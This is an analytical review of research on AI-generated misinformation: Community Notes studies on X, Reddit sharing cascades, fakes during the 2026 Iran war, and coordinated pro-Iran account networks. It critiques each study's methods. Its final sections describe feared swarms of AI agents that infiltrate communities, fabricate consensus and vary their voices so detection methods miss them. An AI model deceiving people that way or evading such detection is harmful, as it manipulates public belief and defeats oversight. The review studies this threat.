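Community Notes have also become a major source of data on how AI-generated falsehoods spread. The volunteers who write the notes often explain that a post is misleading because AI made its picture or video, and X publishes all the notes. Researchers can therefore compare AI-generated falsehoods with other misleading posts, but only those that somebody noticed.

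### Misleading posts on X

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with at least one note that raters had found helpful. They used a language model to classify whether each note referred to AI-generated content, giving it only the notes and not the posts. They counted a post as AI-generated if any of its helpful notes referred to such content. By this measure, 6,024 posts (7.3%) were AI-generated.

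The table shows how much more engagement these posts got than the other misleading posts. The controls include topic, tone, type of media and the author's number of followers.

| | Simple comparison | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (times X showed the post) | 40.2% more | 12.3% more |
| Likes | 47.8% more | 19.3% more |
| Reposts | 16.9% more | 15.9% more |

The first version of the paper used 91,452 posts and estimated that 5.06% of them were AI-generated. After controls, it found that AI-generated posts got 10.8% more reposts, 34% more likes and 10.3% more impressions. Both versions find that AI-generated posts get more engagement, but the advantage in likes fell by almost half from the first version to the later one, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the sample and method.

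To check the labels, three people picked the post in each of 100 pairs that seemed more likely to be AI-generated. Their choices matched the language model's 92% of the time. Choosing between two posts is easier than judging one, though, and the test doesn't measure how often the model mislabels an ordinary post. If it mislabelled 1% of ordinary posts, about 760 of the 6,024 posts in the AI group would be mislabelled.

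The sample also leaves out most misinformation. Its posts averaged about 2 million impressions, and a fake that only 50 people see rarely attracts a note. The sample also misses fakes that nobody recognises and those whose notes never get enough agreement. The 7.3% is therefore a share of popular, successfully challenged posts, not of everything false on X.

Drolsbach and colleagues say that AI-generated falsehoods tend to come from smaller accounts. The accounts that posted them had an average of 596,041 followers, compared with 881,884 for accounts that posted other misleading content. A few celebrity accounts can raise an average substantially, and the paper gives no medians, so the size of a typical account is unclear.

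The evidence on belief is even weaker, and neither of the two sets of ratings is a good guide to whether readers believed the posts. A language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts and 62% of the others as hard to believe, but the researchers had already told it that every post was misleading. Ratings of 3,000 posts in the appendix, apparently from the first version, show the opposite pattern, with 58% of AI-generated posts rated believable compared with 31% of the rest.

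### How much more infectious is that?

In simple contagion, a post with reproduction number R gets R / (1 − R) reposts on average. At R = 0.9 that is 9 reposts. An increase of 15.9% makes it 10.4, which takes an R of about 0.913. An AI-generated post would therefore need to be only 1.4% more infectious at each step to produce the whole difference. At R = 0.5 it would need to be 7.4% more infectious. (Drolsbach and colleagues don't make this calculation.)

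The calculation assumes that reposts keep leading to further reposts. But authors with hundreds of thousands of followers may get most of their reposts directly from those followers. If all their reposts came that way, the AI-generated posts would have to be the full 15.9% more infectious. Repost counts can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they don't record who reposted from whom.

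X also showed the AI-generated posts more often. They got 15.9% more reposts but also 12.3% more impressions, so they got only about 3% more reposts per impression. This figure is rough, and reposts themselves create impressions, but it suggests that people who saw an AI-generated falsehood were not much more inclined to repost it. The survey in 27 European countries found a similarly small difference, where stated willingness to share was 7% higher for AI-made news.

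### A larger set of images and videos

In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 152,000 pairs of notes and posts involving images or videos, from January 2021 to January 2026. They included notes that raters never agreed on, so their sample is less selective. They used keywords and a language model to sort the posts into real media with a false description, edited media and AI-generated media.

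Most of the misleading posts used real media. Among the image posts, 60.2% were real pictures with false descriptions and 16.3% were AI-generated. Among the video posts, 75.6% were real videos with false descriptions and 12.8% were AI-generated. AI's share has been rising, with jumps around the release of new generators such as OpenAI's Sora 2.

Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies were in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all image posts in the sample, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. Roughly a quarter of the viral images would therefore be AI-generated.

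But this measure of virality mostly counts likes, which outnumbered reposts by about seven to one in the data that Drolsbach and colleagues used. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew relatively many likes but relatively few reposts and replies, while real media with false descriptions provoked more discussion. A like doesn't pass a post on to anyone's followers, although it may lead the feed to show the post to more people. An AI-generated picture can therefore score high on this measure without producing an especially large sharing cascade.

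The first note on an AI-generated video typically appeared after 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for a real video with a false description. Among videos that received a note, raters reached agreement for 36% of the AI-generated ones and 30% of the misdescribed ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that visible flaws make AI-generated media easier to verify.

In tests on images from 2023 to 2025, six automated detection systems all caught a smaller share of the newer fakes. One specialised detector recognised 75% of AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. If people are also missing more of the newer fakes, Community Notes data increasingly undercount the most convincing ones.

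### Sharing trees on Reddit

Researchers need the tree of shares, not just a count, to learn how AI-generated falsehoods move through a network. In *When GenAI Meets Fake News*, Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil (2025) tried to reconstruct such trees for images on five Reddit forums. They grouped 5,660 posts into 1,804 cascades, mainly by matching image addresses and using Reddit's records of crossposts (posts forwarded from one forum to another). Automated classifiers then labelled posts as misinformation, AI-generated, both or neither.

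| Label | Average size | Average depth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.32 | 1.32 |
| AI-generated only | 5.13 | 4.13 |
| Misinformation only | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| Both | 26.96 | 25.96 |

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that AI-generated misinformation spreads exceptionally far and deep. But in every row of their table, the average depth is exactly one less than the average size, which happens only if every cascade is a single chain. Their method produced these chains by linking each post to the one immediately before it in time when Reddit had no record of a crosspost. If 27 people independently found the same picture on another site and posted it to Reddit, the method would record a chain 26 steps deep.

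The sizes don't depend on that rule, but they have other problems. The misinformation classifier agreed with human judgement on about 80% of post titles. The posts labelled AI-generated were around 1,300 days old on average, so a typical one dates from 2021 or early 2022 if the researchers collected them in 2025. Convincing image generators were not yet widely available then, so some of the "AI-generated" images may be edited photographs or other images labelled by mistake.

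The statistical model that predicted large cascades almost perfectly has a similar weakness. Its best predictors were how many of a cascade's posts had the misinformation label and how many had the AI label, and both counts naturally rise as a cascade gets longer.

The two studies of X avoid these problems because they don't reconstruct trees. None of the three studies had a map of who follows whom, so they can't show whether hubs, clustering or homophily affect AI-generated falsehoods differently from other falsehoods.

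### The war on Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and fake footage of the war appeared at once. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, a New York Times investigation (Thompson, 2026), identified over 110 different AI-generated images and videos from the first two weeks. They showed explosions that never happened, destruction on streets that were never attacked, and protests by soldiers who don't exist. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes (quoted in EBU, *AI on the frontlines*).

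The US–Israel war on Iran was the most common subject of European fact-checks in March 2026. According to EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), 34 European fact-checking organizations published 1,690 articles that month, and 665 of them (39%) concerned the war. During the shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the figure was 212 out of 1,502 (14%), according to EDMO's *Israel-Iran war* (2025). These counts cover false claims of every kind, including those not made with AI, and they partly reflect what fact-checkers chose to check.

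Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* uses Community Notes to estimate AI's role in misinformation. More than 5,000 notes mentioned AI in the first weeks of the war. Such notes made up about 1.5% of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7% to 8% in early 2026. A note that mentions AI doesn't prove that the post contains AI-generated content, because some notes wrongly call real footage fake and others cite a chatbot as their source. The search terms also included "bot", which people use for any automated account.

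The Jerusalem Post reports on an Israeli Internet Association study of 592 fact-checks about the June 2025 war. It found that over 70% of the false content was real material taken out of context and about a fifth was AI-made.

| Sample | Period | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with a helpful note (Drolsbach and colleagues) | January 2023 to January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Image posts on X with any note (Chrysidis and colleagues) | January 2021 to January 2026 | 16.3% |
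| Video posts on X with any note (Chrysidis and colleagues) | January 2021 to January 2026 | 12.8% |
| All notes on X (Brookings) | Around the 2024 US election | 1.5% |
| All notes on X (Brookings) | Early 2026 | 7% to 8% |
| Fact-checks about the war (Israeli Internet Association) | June 2025 | About 20% |

The first and fourth rows cover overlapping periods but differ by a factor of five, so the estimate depends heavily on the method. The rise from 1.5% to 7–8% is more informative because Brookings used the same method throughout.

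### Who saw the fakes, and who posted them

Dale reports in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* (CNN) that AI-generated fakes about the war got tens of millions of views in just under two weeks. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) has the most detailed figures on source accounts. ISD, a research organization that studies extremism and online manipulation, found two coordinated networks of about 20 accounts each on X. Their posts got 772 million and 370 million views in the war's first month.

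Those view counts cover everything the networks posted, including real news, rumours and AI-generated videos, and one person may account for many views. The larger network's most viewed post, with over 16 million views, listed countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. One of its AI-generated videos, of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, got over 11 million views even though it was labelled as AI-generated.

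The accounts mostly reposted posts from their own network, which made up 82% of their reposts in the larger network and 91% in the smaller one. But most of the reposts that the smaller network received must have come from outside its known accounts, although some of those outside accounts may also have been fake. Its 18 known accounts had about 2,000 posts, which got about 410,000 reposts. If every account had reposted everything from the other 17, that would make only about 34,000 reposts.

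ISD attributes the networks' reach to X's "For You" feed and to large accounts. Accounts with more than 50,000 followers shared or replied to the two networks' posts over 3,000 times. The larger network's accounts had fewer than a million followers between them, so its 772 million views reflect the exposure network more than who had chosen to follow it.

ISD found no proof that a government ran either network. But Tuquero (2026) reports for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that Iran spread AI-generated images through state-affiliated channels and used inauthentic accounts. In the Euronews article *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, Ward (2026) attributes other fakes to individuals who wanted views and the money they bring.

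Some fakes entered professional news through photo agencies, which act as trusted hubs. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that agencies received manipulated images and passed them on to newsrooms across Europe. Some appeared to be AI-generated and others were digitally altered by hand. The largest Dutch news agency, ANP, removed roughly 1,000 photos related to Iran, though not all of them were necessarily fake. A newsroom that trusts its agency has little reason to check each picture, so an error at the agency can reach many audiences that have no links to one another. The agency could also withdraw the pictures from one place, which is impossible once thousands of users have copied a video.

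### Corrections during the war

X announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they were AI-generated. Dale points out that most users aren't in the programme. Brookings adds that enforcement relies on metadata, which people can remove, and on helpful Community Notes, which are rare. X also removed many accounts from the two networks that ISD found, but it's unclear whether X knew that they were connected.

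X's chatbot, Grok, added to the confusion. It wrongly identified several AI-generated images and videos as real, and it flagged real videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes. Many people ask such a chatbot the same question, so the same wrong answer can mislead all of them, and asking a friend who has also consulted it provides no independent check.

None of these sources measured what viewers came to believe. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert whom Dale interviewed, says people believe the fakes and amplify them. ISD thinks the two networks aimed to amuse people rather than convince them. Both may be right about different items, but view counts and reposts can't show which effect was more common.

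Fakes can also make people doubt what is true. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Rigot and Mahsa Alimardani (2026) argue that generative AI lets every side in a war cast lasting doubt on documented events. The article opens with the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. Someone who dismisses real footage of such an event as AI-generated has changed their belief without believing any particular fake, so counting views of fakes would not measure this effect.

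### Could coordinated accounts fake a consensus?

Schroeder and colleagues fear that swarms of AI agents will infiltrate communities and fabricate agreement, though they say the eventual impact of swarms "is not predetermined". The models give this fear some support, because extra personas can supply the several sources that complex contagion requires and add to their operator's weight in DeGroot averaging.

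Whether AI swarms have appeared on platforms depends on how a swarm is defined. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* defines one as several AI-driven agents that keep partly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to responses and pursue a common aim with some independence. This definition excludes simple botnets, personas that people largely direct, and human campaigns that use AI only to make content. Both networks described by ISD were coordinated and shared AI-generated videos, but ISD reports no sign that AI agents ran them.

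There is better evidence that operators place accounts inside communities. The Jerusalem Post reports a Clemson University study of accounts that had long posted about Scottish politics, including independence, and then switched to pro-Iran war content in early March 2026. Metadata connected eight of the nine Instagram accounts to Iran. Some accounts posted fakes, such as an AI-generated image of a destroyed American base. Followers who had come for Scottish politics would have heard about the war from accounts they already knew. This is consistent with the argument that operators infiltrate communities, but it does not yet show that they created a false consensus that changed anyone's mind.

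CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars* contains a rare measurement of network structure from this episode. The think tank chose 19 accounts on Bluesky, a smaller platform similar to X, because they behaved like accounts in earlier Iranian operations. It doesn't claim to have proved a connection to Iran, and the study covers all kinds of posts, not just AI-generated ones.

The people who reposted these accounts fell into 15 communities with few links between them. Eleven communities relied heavily on a single account, and only three interacted with more than one. A few accounts also received most of the reposts. If the accounts were meant to surround people with several agreeing voices, this pattern suggests that they mostly failed, because a person would usually have heard from only one of them.

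However, the map links people to the 19 accounts they interacted with, not to each other. Its communities will therefore tend to form around individual accounts even if the people in them are closely connected elsewhere. The study shows that the accounts' audiences overlapped little, but not that stories couldn't cross from one audience to another.

### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can point out that deceivers don't need AI. Real footage with a false description costs nothing to make, and it still accounts for most misleading images and videos. Brookings reports that AI-generated content didn't derail the elections of 2024 and that notes mentioning AI remained a small minority in 2026, even at their peak.

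The most shareable posts may not need to be fake. In the CSIS data, posts that played on divisions within Western countries got about 41% more reposts than the baseline, while posts about Iran's military strength, which the fake missile videos promoted, got about 35% fewer. Distrust of leaders and complaints about petrol prices were already common in the United States, so an operator only had to repeat them.

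Attention to the subject also fades. EDMO (2026) reported in July that the share of detected disinformation about the Iran war had fallen by another two percentage points. A campaign tied to one event may therefore have too little time for slow persuasion to work.

These points are good evidence that AI-generated falsehoods did not dominate social networks by early 2026. They are weaker evidence against the presence of coordinated AI accounts, because researchers find such accounts through signs of clumsy coordination. ISD looked for accounts that posted identical text within a short time, reposted each other constantly and had similar names. Agents that wrote in different voices and adapted to each community would show fewer of these signs, so a study like this would be less likely to detect them.
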